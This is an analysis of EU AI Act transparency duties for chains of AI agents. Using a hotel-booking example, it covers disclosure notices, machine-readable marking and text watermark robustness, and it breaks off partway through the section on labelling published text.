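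*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a small interview study, suggests how much detail to show. Its 13 participants had built multi-agent systems at one large technology company. One thought that developers needed detail to find faults, but that ordinary users benefited more from summaries. Another wanted logs that would let both groups follow the agents' communication step by step. P could satisfy both participants by showing Ana a two-sentence summary with a link to the full record. But the participants were builders, some in non-technical roles, and the study did not test whether consumers like Ana would read either version.

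The proposed Digital Fairness Act would affect when Ana receives the disclosure. If she chose to confirm each booking, the assistant would have to show her key information before she committed, and the disclosure could go on the same screen. If she chose not to confirm bookings, she might not learn about the other agents until after the contract was made. Busch argues that agents acting without a final human check need stronger safeguards in their design, such as renewed confirmation above a certain value. The assistant could then include the disclosure when it asks Ana to confirm an expensive booking.

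The Commission uses "should" for these reminders but "must" for naming the principal, although the reminders seem to have the stronger legal basis. P's assistant deals directly with Ana, so Article 50(1) clearly applies to it, and the reminders concern the fact that it is an AI, which the article mentions. An authority would still struggle to fine P for omitting a reminder if the first notice was clear.

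### How a signature could carry the principal's name

Any agent can claim in an e-mail to act for a particular person or company, so the claim alone doesn't prove that it does. In a footnote to paragraph 36, the Commission suggests digital wallets as a solution. These can hold electronic attestations, which are signed statements about a person or company or, in this case, about an agent's identity and authority.

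Member states must provide EU Digital Identity Wallets for individuals and other users by the end of 2026. European Business Wallets would do a similar job for companies. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and in July 2026 the Guidelines still described them as proposed.

Two research papers explain what the attestations might contain. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, linked to information that others can consult before dealing with that instance. They consider IDs most justified where systems make financial transactions or contact people, and N's subagent at least contacts people. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons, with one token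 that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent and one that records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

No EU rule prescribes how to combine these ideas, but in the hotel booking they could work as follows:

1. Ana uses her wallet to prove her identity to P.
2. She signs a delegation that allows P's assistant to book one room for two nights, for no more than €300, before Friday.
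3. P signs a narrower delegation that allows N's subagent to negotiate but not to pay. It refers to Ana's delegation without revealing her name.
4. The subagent sends its own identifier and P's delegation to the hotel's booking agent with its first message.
5. The hotel's software checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date, and whether anyone has withdrawn the authority.
6. Marek sees a line stating that an AI agent is writing for P on behalf of a customer.
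7. Once Ana approves the terms, the assistant releases her name for the booking.

Only the sixth step informs Marek. The third protects Ana's privacy, provided that the hotel can trust P's statement that a real customer exists.

Signatures would show who gave the subagent its authority, but not whether it behaved well. A subagent with a valid delegation can still misunderstand Marek's answer, and a fraudster can hold a genuine credential in the name of a company set up last week. The chain of signatures would also be incomplete if N's subagent handed part of the negotiation to another agent that could not sign. The hotel could then verify P's authority only up to N and would have to take the rest on trust.

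## Must messages between agents be marked as AI-generated?

Providers don't have to mark messages between agents that no person sees. They must mark text, pictures, sound and video that an agent produces for people, even if another agent delivers them. So N must mark the paragraph its subagent writes for Ana, although N probably doesn't have to give her notice.

### Content instead of interaction

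Article 50(1) applies when a person and an AI system deal with each other, while Article 50(2) applies to what the system produces. According to the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the July text of the Guidelines, a provider has a duty to mark content as AI-generated if its AI system can generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text, unless an exception applies. The duty applies even if nobody replies to the content or can reply to it. It protects everyone likely to come across the content, as well as authorities, researchers, media and platforms that check where content comes from.

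The word "directly", which is probably why N need not notify Ana, does not appear in these conditions. Ana reads the subagent's paragraph, and receiving it through P's assistant does not affect whether it must be marked. Article 50(2) also has no exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious, so P must mark the assistant's summary even though Ana knows that an AI wrote it. She will not see the mark, but P must make sure she has a way to check the text and get a result she can read.

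The European Commission defines text broadly, as a sequence of characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret, so two agents that negotiate over a room in English produce text. The Commission nevertheless excludes messages between agents from the marking duty in Article 50(2), because the purpose of marking is to help people tell AI content from other content. Article 50(5) supports this reading, because it treats the mark as information for natural persons. But Article 50(2) does not specify who receives the content, and none of its express exceptions covers messages between agents. The exclusion therefore has a weaker basis in the Act than the one for notices, which follows from the words "natural persons" in Article 50(1), and a court could read it more narrowly than the Commission does.

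### Which outputs of an agent need a mark?

In paragraph 63, the European Commission says that if an agent's action results in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark that output. Web requests and browser actions need no mark if the provider does not intend people to perceive them directly. Nor do intermediate steps such as reasoning and "chain of thought", the text that a model writes while working out an answer. The Commission mentioned web requests in its May draft but added reasoning only in July.

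Some assistants show their reasoning to the user. If P's assistant tells Ana that it rejected a cheaper hotel because the reception closes at ten, she is reading AI-generated text. The Guidelines mention reasoning without distinguishing whether the user sees it, but they treat it as an intermediate step. Text on Ana's screen is no longer intermediate, so P should mark it.

A web request can also carry text for a person, such as an entry in a hotel's special requests box. The request itself needs no mark, but the entry probably does, as far as marking is technically feasible in a plain text box. That holds even if N owes no notice to the staff member who reads it.

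Paragraph 68 lists four kinds of output that need no mark:

- short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols, such as single words, image captions and interface labels;
- source code, including comments that form an integral part of it, as well as database queries, configuration files and machine-readable specifications;
- messages that only machines exchange and process, such as agent-to-agent communication;
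- intermediate outputs in closed production workflows.

Under this list, a room rate in a data field needs no mark, but sending a paragraph for Ana inside a data file does not by itself exempt it. William Fry made a similar distinction for code in its commentary on the draft. The firm thought the exclusion probably covered comments inside the code but not separate documentation or explanations for users, and warned that the boundary was uncertain. The final text confirms that comments are excluded. A paragraph about a hotel is more like documentation, since the computer does not need it to run anything.

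The duty also does not cover systems that only reproduce or forward existing content. If B's booking agent passes N's question to Marek unchanged, B need not mark the question because it did not generate it. The European Commission also exempts internal analysis that extracts and structures data without summarising it. P's assistant could copy dates and prices into an internal table without marking them, but it must mark the summary it writes for Ana. The draft required marks on translations, but the final text treats translation as a minor alteration, so the subagent could translate Marek's answer into Portuguese for Ana without marking it.

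### When does a message stop being machine-to-machine?

Messages between agents are excluded from the marking requirement only if the provider intends them exclusively for machines and software processes them automatically without exposing them to people. The European Commission's draft contained both requirements. In July, the Commission added agent-to-agent communication as an example, on the condition that it is "not perceived by natural persons". The Commission's Q&A page repeats the exclusion without the example or the added condition.

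When a provider designs an agent, it can know its own intentions but not who will read a message a year later. N must have its marking working before the subagent goes on the market. On a literal reading, N could comply when the subagent sends a message and be in breach when somebody at the hotel opens it. To be safe, N would have to mark every message, so the exclusion would be of little use to it.

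The literal reading also produces odd results. When two GibberLink agents switch from speech to data tones, a receptionist who picks up the phone can hear the tones, so she literally perceives them. But under paragraph 67, the duty does not target content that people are not meant to interpret, verify or act on, if it is also unrelated to the aim of preventing deception. The receptionist would learn nothing useful from a mark on the tones. Content must therefore do more than reach someone's senses to count as "perceived".

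We think the better test is whether the provider could reasonably foresee, when it designed the agent, that people would read the messages as part of its normal use. The European Commission applies similar reasoning to foreign providers in paragraph 10, where incidental or unforeseeable use of an output in the EU does not by itself trigger the duties. The difficulty is that the Commission added the condition about perception to a sentence that already mentioned exposure to humans, so it presumably wanted the condition to have an effect of its own. It may have wanted to stop providers from declaring messages machine-to-machine when they know that people read them, but a foreseeability test would also prevent this.

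### Logs, transcripts and stored messages

Occasional technical inspection should not create a duty to mark messages between agents, even though any provider can foresee that engineers will read logs. When an engineer at N opens the subagent's messages after a failed booking, the condition about perception is literally no longer met. But she knows that software wrote them, and the subagent did not produce them to be read for faults. The exclusion would hardly ever apply if her reading ended it, because companies that run agents need to inspect what went wrong.

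If B sells its booking agent with a dashboard on which hotel managers read the day's negotiations, however, people read the messages as an ordinary part of the product. B then cannot claim that the messages are exclusively for machines, and it must mark what its agent writes. The dashboard also displays the subagent's half of each conversation, which N generated. N has never seen the dashboard, but it can expect some hotels to supervise the software that sells their rooms. An authority could therefore reasonably ask N to mark messages in ordinary language that go to other companies. N can predict with more confidence whether people will read messages that stay inside its own systems.

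Stored messages may be shown to a person after they are sent. If P gives Ana a link to the full record of the negotiation, the messages in it become content for a person, so there is more text to mark. P knows about the link when it designs the assistant, but N does not unless P tells it.

If there is no such link and P retrieves the messages only because Ana complains, P could mark the messages when it exports them. The European Commission allows marking after generation (paragraph 74) and describes first exposure as the moment when a person wants to verify the content and opens the detection tool (paragraph 77). A mark added before Ana receives the file would therefore reach her in time. This gives both companies a practical way to handle a disclosure that neither had planned, though it does not make P responsible for marking N's text.

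### A forum for agents with human readers

Moltbook opened in early 2026 as a forum where AI agents post and comment and people may watch. The exclusion for agent-to-agent communication does not apply to such a forum, because its public pages are there for people to read, even though the agents address each other. An agent's provider must mark its posts as AI-generated, even when a person lets the agent post for fun. The forum's operator does not have this duty if it only hosts the posts.

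Article 50(2) does not exempt AI agents' forum posts just because readers come to watch AI agents and so are not deceived. That readers know this would be a good argument under Article 50(1), which exempts obvious AI and in any case does not cover readers who cannot reply, since they do not interact with the agents. The closest exemption under Article 50(2) is for content such as video games. Conventus Law interpreted the draft version as depending on players' awareness that the game is fiction and on the absence of any deceptive purpose. The final version covers only content that people consume immediately and nobody records or stores, and only where marking is not technically feasible. Forum posts do not qualify because they stay online.

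Marking such posts would also be useful because readers copy striking ones to other sites, where nothing shows that an agent wrote them. People can also pretend to be agents when they post. A reader who wants to know which posts really come from software could look for a mark, though a missing mark would prove little.

A forum that only agents can open is closer to the hotel negotiation, and its posts need no mark as long as people do not access it. An agent built for general use can end up on either kind of forum, so its provider cannot rely on the exclusion in advance and needs to build in marking from the start.

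### Closed production workflows

The rule is clearer for companies that use several agents to make a film, a game or an advertisement. In closed industrial and product-development workflows, only the final output needs a mark. If one agent drafts a script, another draws a storyboard and a third renders the advertisement, the provider only has to ensure that the finished advertisement is marked. Staff can look at the script and storyboard in the meantime because this rule, unlike the exclusion for agents' messages, applies even if people perceive the intermediate outputs.

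The European Commission included this exclusion in the draft and in July added a sentence explicitly limiting the duty to the final output. For production workflows, this answers AFME's question about intermediate and final outputs. A hotel booking is neither industrial production nor product development, so P cannot rely on this rule for the negotiation. P can usually still avoid marking the negotiation messages under the exclusion for agents' messages, but only if people don't read them.

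### The business-to-business exemption

Under paragraph 87, some "industrial" or "business to business" applications need no marks at all. The exemption does not apply to public or consumer-facing systems, and the provider must meet three conditions together:

1. The output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design, a maintenance report or internal documentation.
2. Only a limited, pre-defined number of people see and process it, all of them professionals within the provider's and the deployer's organisations.
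3. Nobody intends to share it outside the company or make it usable by outsiders, and safeguards such as access controls prevent foreseeable misuse.

A factory's maintenance agents would qualify for the exemption if they wrote fault reports that only five named technicians could open. The negotiation between N's subagent and B's booking agent would not qualify, even though it takes place between businesses, because an offer for a room is commercial rather than technical and leaves the company that generated it. The exemption's name is therefore misleading, since it helps businesses whose outputs stay inside the company rather than businesses that deal with each other.

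The exemption may protect N when its engineers read the subagent's internal error reports. It cannot protect P when engineers read the assistant's messages, because the assistant is consumer-facing. P therefore has to rely on the exclusion for agents' messages. It is also unclear how the exemption works when the provider and deployer are separate companies, since staff of both may see the output even if nobody intends to share it outside "the company".

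A separate exemption for real-time content, which also covers games, may apply to phone calls. If N's subagent phones a hotel, its synthetic voice is audio that a person can hear. N might not have to mark it if nobody records the call, marking is not technically feasible, and the receptionist knows that the voice is artificial. The notice at the start of the call would meet the last condition. The exemption would not apply if the hotel records the call, and N may have no way of knowing whether it does.

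### What industry asked for

In its response to the consultation, BSA (2026), a trade association for the software industry, asked for broader relief, including exemptions for certain business-to-business and professional uses. It also wanted marking to be based on interoperable industry standards, such as metadata that records where content comes from. A month later, in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), associations representing companies from model developers to deployers welcomed the Commission's effort to give guidance but expressed "significant concerns" about the draft. The Commission approved the final text 17 days later.

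The Commission kept the business-to-business exemption narrow instead of exempting professional use in general. It added that public and consumer-facing systems do not qualify, and it split the draft's two conditions into three. The split changes little, because the draft already barred companies from sharing the output externally. Industry gained more from the Commission's longer list of outputs that need no mark. The draft mentioned source code without elaborating, whereas the final text also covers comments, queries, configuration files and software libraries. Agents exchange a lot of this material, so their providers benefit more from the list than from the business-to-business exemption.

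### Marking everything or marking at the exit

A provider could mark all the text its agents write, or only the text that leaves the chain of agents to reach a person. If it marks everything, it does not have to predict who will read a message. Text that ends up in dashboards, complaints and public forums is also covered, and the provider may be able to rely on a compliant marking method built into the underlying model. However, the provider would bear the cost of marking many messages that nobody will read, and the European Commission accepts in paragraph 85 that costs can be a factor where marks would bring little benefit.

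Marking at the exit avoids this burden, but it works only if the provider controls the exit. P can mark the summary there because it controls the screen on which Ana reads it. N doesn't control that screen, so if it leaves its paragraph unmarked because P will mark the whole summary, it depends on P's software. Paragraph 74 lets providers rely on a third party's marking method, but N would still have to demonstrate compliance, and P's contractual promise to mark the summary would not be enough if the marks were missing.

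It is therefore better for N to mark all ordinary-language text that goes to people or to other companies' agents, and to leave structured data and messages inside its own systems unmarked. P can mark what appears on Ana's screen and leave the assistant's internal instructions unmarked. This differs slightly from our advice on notices, because somebody may have to read an unnecessary notice, whereas an unnecessary mark does not bother anyone.

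For the hotel booking, the minimum duties are as follows.

| Step | Output | Must anyone mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The assistant's instructions to the subagent | No, because only software reads them |
| 2 | The subagent's paragraph for Ana | Yes, N, even though the assistant delivers it |
| 3 | Dates and room rates in data fields | No |
| 3 | Offers and counter-offers in English | No, unless people foreseeably read them, for example on a dashboard or through a link to the record |
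| 5 | The written summary | Yes, P |
| 5 | The generated picture of the room | Yes, P |

The question that reaches Marek in step 4 also needs N's mark, because a person reads it. The business-to-business exemption does not apply, since Marek works for neither the provider nor the deployer of the subagent. His answer needs no mark, because he wrote it himself.

The picture in step 5 needs a mark because the assistant generated it. If the assistant showed Ana the hotel's own photograph, no mark would be needed, because the assistant would only be reproducing existing content. P could also crop the photograph slightly or adjust its brightness without marking it. But if the assistant added a sea view that the room doesn't have, P would have to mark the photograph, because the addition would change what it shows.

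## Do marks survive when one agent rewrites another's output?

Marks in plain text often don't survive rewriting. If N's subagent writes a marked paragraph for Ana and P's assistant rewords it, N's mark may be too weak to detect. The booking can still comply with Article 50(2), because the assistant has generated new text, which P must mark. But translations and short summaries can leave Ana with unmarked AI-generated text even though neither company has broken the rules.

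### Signed metadata, watermarks and logs

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to record in the metadata that AI generated or manipulated the content, and to sign and time-stamp this record so that tampering can be detected. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets these requirements, although the Code does not name it. C2PA is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its signature covers both the record and a digital fingerprint of the content, so software can detect changes to either. Metadata is easy to check, but it is lost if any program that handles the file removes it or fails to copy it.

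A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people cannot perceive. In a picture it is a set of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text it can be a statistical preference for certain words. The watermark therefore remains when someone copies the content into another file.

Logging adds nothing to the content. The provider keeps a copy of what its system wrote and later checks whether a given text is in the log. Fingerprinting instead stores a condensed description, which can still match a picture or recording after some changes. The Code makes both optional, and neither is sufficient alone. The first draft had required them "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A log would be of little help to Ana, because the log's exact copy of N's paragraph will not match the assistant's new version.

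For pictures, sound, video and "containerised" text, such as a PDF or a Word document, the Code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chat message, has nowhere to put metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, because current techniques cannot mark it reliably. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model works with. Two hundred of them make about 150 words of English.)

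This limits what N has to do in step 4 of the hotel booking. The duty to mark covers N's question to Marek, but the question is only a sentence or two long. If the subagent sends it as plain text, the Code doesn't require any mark that N could add. N could add metadata if it sent the question in a file format that supports metadata.

### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known method, the green-list watermark, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from candidates to which it has given scores. The watermark influences that choice:

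1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. To check a text, a detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model.

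A text without the watermark should contain green tokens roughly in proportion to the green list's share of the vocabulary. The detector calculates how far the actual count exceeds that expectation:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the expected green share and G is the number of green tokens. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, or how much the count would typically vary by chance.

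In an invented example, N's paragraph has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. Without a watermark, we would expect 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 110, the surplus is 60 and z is about 9.8. The detector easily identifies the paragraph as watermarked, because a common threshold is 4, which text without the watermark would exceed by chance only about once in 30,000 cases.

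Suppose P's assistant rewrites the paragraph at the same length and only 62 green tokens remain. The surplus is 12 and z is about 2.0. Roughly one in 40 unmarked texts would score at least that high, so a detector that reported a watermark at this level would wrongly attribute many human texts to AI. The rewritten paragraph would need 75 green tokens to pass the threshold.

### How much rewriting a watermark can withstand

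In the example, a fifth of the surplus survived the rewriting, but the detector needed about two fifths. Whether a token is green depends on the token before it, so the assistant can keep many of N's words and still not preserve enough of the surplus. A word that it keeps but puts after a different word counts as green only by chance.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. After the rewriting, 31% of the tokens were green instead of the expected 25%. The same share would produce a z of 4 in a text of about 830 tokens. In a 2023 follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A long research report that one agent rewrites for another might therefore keep a detectable mark, but a hotel summary is probably too short.

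Summarising weakens a watermark more than paraphrasing does, because it shortens the text as well as replacing words. Translation weakens it even more. The green-list detector counts tokens regardless of meaning, so if an agent translates N's English paragraph into Portuguese, almost every token changes and we would expect a z-score close to zero.

Booking texts are also hard to watermark. The hotel's name, the dates and the price are fixed, so the model cannot favour green tokens when it writes them. It has more choice of words in a paragraph about why N's subagent chose the hotel than in a list of cancellation terms.

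The Code lists paraphrasing and "translation cycles" among the ordinary operations that marks should withstand as far as technically feasible, but it sets no detection rate for them. Until recognised tests emerge, the European Commission leaves signatories to use internal benchmarks and industry practice. They must measure how accuracy varies with the length and subject of the text, and use the same measures on altered text. But if N reported that its watermark survived 80% of paraphrases and P reported 60%, we could conclude that N's was better only if both had used similar texts, the same degree of rewriting and the same false positive rate.

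### What the law expects of a mark

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission defines the four requirements in paragraph 79 of the Guidelines. The last column of the table applies them to N's paragraph.

| Requirement | Meaning | N's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's marks and lets people distinguish its AI content | Someone who checks the paragraph gets a result they can understand |
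| Reliable | It identifies AI content accurately under normal conditions | The detector finds the mark before any rewriting, as it does with z at 9.8 |
| Robust | It still does so after common alterations and attacks | The detector should still find the mark after rewriting, but with z at 2.0 it does not |
| Interoperable | It works across different companies' systems | People can check the paragraph without first working out which company's detector to use |

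N does not automatically break the law when its watermark fails the third test. The Commission assesses a provider's techniques together, taking into account cost and the limits of each type of content, and N need not use a method that is still experimental or that nobody offers. If no mature technique would have preserved the mark in a short paragraph, N has probably done enough. But N must adopt better techniques as they become established, even if it lacks the money or staff, because feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources.

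IPTC states that no technical solution currently meets all four criteria, but under the Code, a suitable combination of techniques is expected to meet the requirements where one technique cannot. Combining techniques helps with pictures, where a watermark can remain after the metadata is lost, but free-form text has only the watermark.

### Why the booking can still comply

P's assistant generates new text instead of just passing on N's paragraph. The European Commission's Guidelines list summaries, as well as paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning, among the outputs that need marks. P must therefore mark the new version whether or not N's watermark is still detectable. If P does so, anyone who checks the summary with a suitable detector will correctly find that an AI system generated it.

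The result will not show that N's subagent wrote an earlier version, and Article 50(2) does not require it to. Under paragraph 73, providers need not record "a full provenance chain" of where content came from and how it changed. P can replace N's mark with its own.

Some organisations wanted the Code to go further. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, distinguished information about people from information about the tools, models and operations used, and asked for the latter to be mandatory. It also wanted signatories to keep existing marks and add their own. In the final Code, the Commission only encourages companies to record the names of the system and its provider and the time of generation. Signatories must make their best efforts to keep existing metadata marks when their system transforms somebody else's content. They have no equivalent duty to preserve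 watermarks, the only kind of mark N's free-form paragraph could carry.

WITNESS's proposal would have helped anyone investigating a false statement in Ana's summary. With a record of each operation, P could see whether N's subagent had invented the hotel's sea view or the assistant had added it while rewriting. P can still require such records from N by contract.

### Where marks disappear

The clearest gap arises because AI translations don't have to be marked. Suppose N marks its paragraph, which is in English, and P's assistant only translates it for Ana. The watermark is lost in translation and P doesn't have to add another, so Ana can't use a detector to find out that one AI wrote the text and another translated it.

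P's reliance on the exception is open to challenge. Article 50(2) exempts systems that do not substantially alter "the input data provided by the deployer", but N's paragraph came from another agent. An authority could argue that the exception is meant for people who translate their own text, and that a translation of AI-generated text is still AI-generated. We think this would be a sensible reading, but the Commission lists translations as exempt without limiting this to human-written originals. If the assistant includes the translated paragraph in its own summary, P must mark the summary whether or not the exception covers the translation.

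The 200-token limit creates a second gap. If the assistant condenses a marked paragraph of 600 tokens into a message of 150, N's watermark will probably be undetectable, and the Code does not require P to add one. A short AI-generated message is no less likely to mislead Ana than a long one. The limit reflects what the technology can do, and the Commission expects it to fall as methods improve.

Metadata can be lost at the last step even if no AI system is involved. If N's subagent puts its paragraph in a PDF with signed metadata and P's software copies only the text into a chat window, the metadata is lost. A paragraph of more than 200 tokens would still have its watermark, but a shorter one would have no mark at all. P would not have to mark the text if it only reproduced it. The mark on the generated picture of the room is more likely to survive, because its watermark should withstand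 compression, cropping and screenshots. Signatories must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata, but that does not help when a messaging program removes it automatically.

A chain also fails if the last agent to rewrite the text adds no mark. That agent's provider may be breaking the law, or may still be relying on the transitional period for older systems. N's watermark may survive by chance if the text is long, but N cannot ensure this because it has no control over what a later agent writes.

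### When two watermarks overlap

P's assistant may copy part of N's paragraph and write the rest itself. Suppose it copies 100 of the summary's 300 tokens from N and writes the other 200. Suppose also that 55% of the tokens in each part are green under the key of the company whose agent wrote that part, and 25% are green under the other company's key.

P's detector finds 135 green tokens, where we would expect 75 by chance, giving a z-score of 8.0. N's detector finds 105, giving a z-score of 4.0, which is right at the threshold. N's passage alone would have scored about 6.9. Mixing the two texts weakened both signals, and a slightly longer summary would make N's undetectable. This matters little to Ana as long as P's mark is clear. It matters more in a report that combines text from ten agents. If the agent that combines the text adds no mark of its own, each watermark might cover too little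 of the report to be detected.

The summary may also quote Marek. If P's detector reports that the text is AI-generated, Ana might conclude that the promise of a late check-in came from a machine. Signatories may, but need not, show which parts or what proportion of a text their system generated. P can avoid the confusion by attributing the quote to a member of the hotel's staff in the summary.

Another difficulty is knowing which detector to use. Each watermark normally needs its own, and Ana has never heard of N. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable in at least one of these ways:

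- a standard method of access that sends a query to the right detector;
- a "signpost", a publicly readable sign in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a detector that several companies share;
- another solution that works comparably well.

The Code has no rule for text or pictures that several providers have watermarked in turn. But it requires that the interoperability solution not weaken other watermarks in the same content, so a signpost from P should not damage N's watermark.

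Ana may not get access to a text detector. Because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable, the Code temporarily allows signatories to restrict detection to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 75 of the Guidelines, under which the means of detection must be available to people who may see the content. There is a good reason for the restriction, since a result with a high error rate could mislead her. But under it, the mark on a chat message protects her only if somebody else checks it.

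### Relying on the model maker's marks

N and P may not be able to use the green-list method described above, because it changes how the model chooses each token, and a company that buys access to a model often receives only the finished text. In that case, the company needs the model's maker to apply the watermark, or it must use a technique that adds one afterwards.

The European Commission (paragraph 74) lets N rely on marks from the model's maker or a specialised supplier, but N must still show that the marks comply with Article 50(2). The Code makes this easier by letting N use the supplier's documentation and test results. N should not rely on these alone, because N could not tell from a test on long English essays whether the watermark works in a 250-token paragraph about a hotel.

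P cannot rely on N's mark in the same way, because the watermark was in N's wording, which P's assistant has replaced. P needs a method for marking the text its assistant writes.

Marks from the model's maker could work particularly well in a chain. If N's subagent and P's assistant use the same model and watermark key, each rewrite adds a new watermark that the same detector can find. Even a translation would carry one, because the model generates the translated text token by token. The maker's watermark would therefore close the translation gap without a change in the law.

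But the European Commission only encourages model makers to add watermarks, and Freshfields reports that the final Code's requirements for them are softer than the drafts' were. If N's supplier offers no watermark, N might argue that marking is not feasible. That argument seems weak if other suppliers offer one, because feasibility is an objective test. It is somewhat stronger if N would have to rebuild its agent around another model, since the Commission also takes account of "the specific technical architecture".

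The European Commission's signatories page (2026) lists 95 organisations that have signed the Code's section on marks, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Code's mandatory measures on marks apply to the finished systems these companies sell, such as chatbots, so an agent built on their models may still produce unmarked text. N should ask its supplier whether text it receives through a programming interface also carries a watermark.

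### What signing the Code changes

The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board did on 9 July, according to Reed Smith (2026). If P signs it, authorities will focus on whether P has carried out the Code's measures, and they may reduce a fine because of its commitments. If N does not sign, it should compare its own measures with the Code and explain how they achieve compliance. The European Commission warns on its page about the Code that different national authorities may then assess those measures individually.

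The Code's section on marks contains no measure for agents. The adequacy finding therefore gives P an accepted method for marking the summary, but none for handling text that has already passed through N's subagent. P's signature does not bind N. For a chain of agents, the most useful part of the Code is probably the interoperability deadline, because it could let one detector recognise marks from companies that have no contract with each other.

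### Can current pipelines meet the duty?

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, argue that providers cannot comply with Article 50(2) by adding marks to finished systems. They examine two uses of AI, generating artificial training data and automated fact-checking, and conclude that the duty conflicts with how both work. The paper refers to the December 2025 draft of the Code and contains no experiments.

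The fact-checking example resembles a chain of agents. A system finds a claim, retrieves evidence from several sources, assigns a verdict and writes an explanation, which a journalist then edits. Schmitt and colleagues argue that a watermark is unlikely to survive the editing, and that no existing metadata format can record how much each source contributed to the verdict. They also argue that a legal requirement of reliability fits badly with models that give different answers to the same question.

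Part of Schmitt and colleagues' argument assumes that every output needs both a mark people can see and one machines can read. The Commission interprets the law less strictly. In paragraph 71 of the Guidelines, it requires only machine-readable marks, and people need to get a readable result only when they use the detector. This removes much of the conflict the paper finds in training data, where visible marks could distort what a model learns. An invisible watermark could still distort it, although data that only software processes may not need a mark at all.

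The objection about sources is also much weaker, because providers do not have to record a text's full history. Reliability concerns how accurately the detector recognises the provider's content, and the green-list test can measure this even though the model does not produce the same text each time. For example, a model could write 100 different hotel summaries, and all of them could pass the test.

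Schmitt and colleagues make a stronger case about editing, citing the 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues to show that text watermarks are fragile. The Kirchenbauer group's follow-up suggests that their fragility depends heavily on the length of the text, but fact-checkers' explanations and messages about hotel rooms are often short. Schmitt and colleagues are also right that nobody has yet settled how much loss of a mark the law tolerates. The later Guidelines explain what "technically feasible" means but give no figure that N could test against.

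In the newsroom, a person makes the last changes, and Article 50(2) does not require a journalist to put a watermark back. In the hotel booking, the last writer is P's assistant, whose provider has to mark what it generates, so the loss of N's watermark is easier to repair. But if the assistant marks its summary and then sends it to a separate translation tool, Ana may receive an unmarked text. P should therefore apply the mark after the last rewriting or translation, or use a translation model that adds its own.

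## Who must label the result when a person passes it on or publishes it?

A person who passes on an agent's text must label it only if they use the agent professionally and publish the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. An employee who sends an agent's draft to a single customer therefore does not have to label it, and the customer may not be entitled to a notice either. The duty to label deep fakes applies more often because it does not depend on publication.

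### An employee between the agent and the reader

Suppose P employs a clerk to check the e-mails that N's subagent writes to hotels. Under paragraph 30 of the Guidelines, N does not have to give notice for an e-mail that the clerk has properly reviewed and sent as the main interlocutor. But the European Commission warns that providers should not use the "mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" to avoid the duty. The Commission's May draft did not include this warning.

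Paragraph 30 does not define proper review. The closest guidance is the test for published text in paragraph 134, which requires a person with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance. For a booking e-mail, this would mean checking the dates, the price and any question against what the customer asked for.

A clerk who approves 400 e-mails in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. That may be enough for a three-line question about late check-in if the customer's request is on the same screen, but not for the latest offer in a long negotiation, so the number of e-mails alone doesn't determine whether she has reviewed them. If she selects 50 e-mails from a list and releases them together, she has reviewed none of them. If she reads every tenth e-mail, the other nine still need a notice, because the Commission requires disclosure for each output that no human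 has reviewed.

The hotel must also be dealing mainly with her. If its reply goes back to the subagent, which drafts the next message, the hotel is still dealing mainly with the subagent, even if she read the first message carefully. The hotel is dealing mainly with her if replies come to her and she decides what to answer, using the subagent's drafts as a starting point.

N cannot watch her work. It can design the subagent to keep the notice in every e-mail unless she opens the draft and sends it from her own account, but she may still send it without reading it. P, as the deployer, has no duty under Article 50(1) to give her more time. An authority would probably have to check the software's logs, where it might find that she approved most e-mails within two seconds.

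### What needs a label

Under Article 50(4), the deployer must label deep fakes and certain published texts, even if the provider has already marked them.

The definition of a deep fake is wider than the everyday meaning. The European Commission includes persons, objects, places and events that don't exist but plausibly could, and the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. The deployer has to consider everyone likely to see the content, including children and older people, and content that would mislead just one of these groups may count as a deep fake. This is stricter than the Article 50(1) test of whether it is obvious that someone is dealing with AI, which is based on an average person.

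The generated picture of Ana's hotel room could be a deep fake. One of the Commission's examples is an advertising image that makes a product look better than it is, and a realistic picture of a room that nobody photographed could mislead Ana in the same way. If P set its assistant to illustrate every booking, P is probably the deployer and should label the picture. If Ana asked for the picture herself, the use is arguably hers, and private use is exempt. The Guidelines do not specify who deploys a consumer's assistant, so P would be safer showing the hotel's own photograph.

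Text needs a label only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has published it, so that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay.
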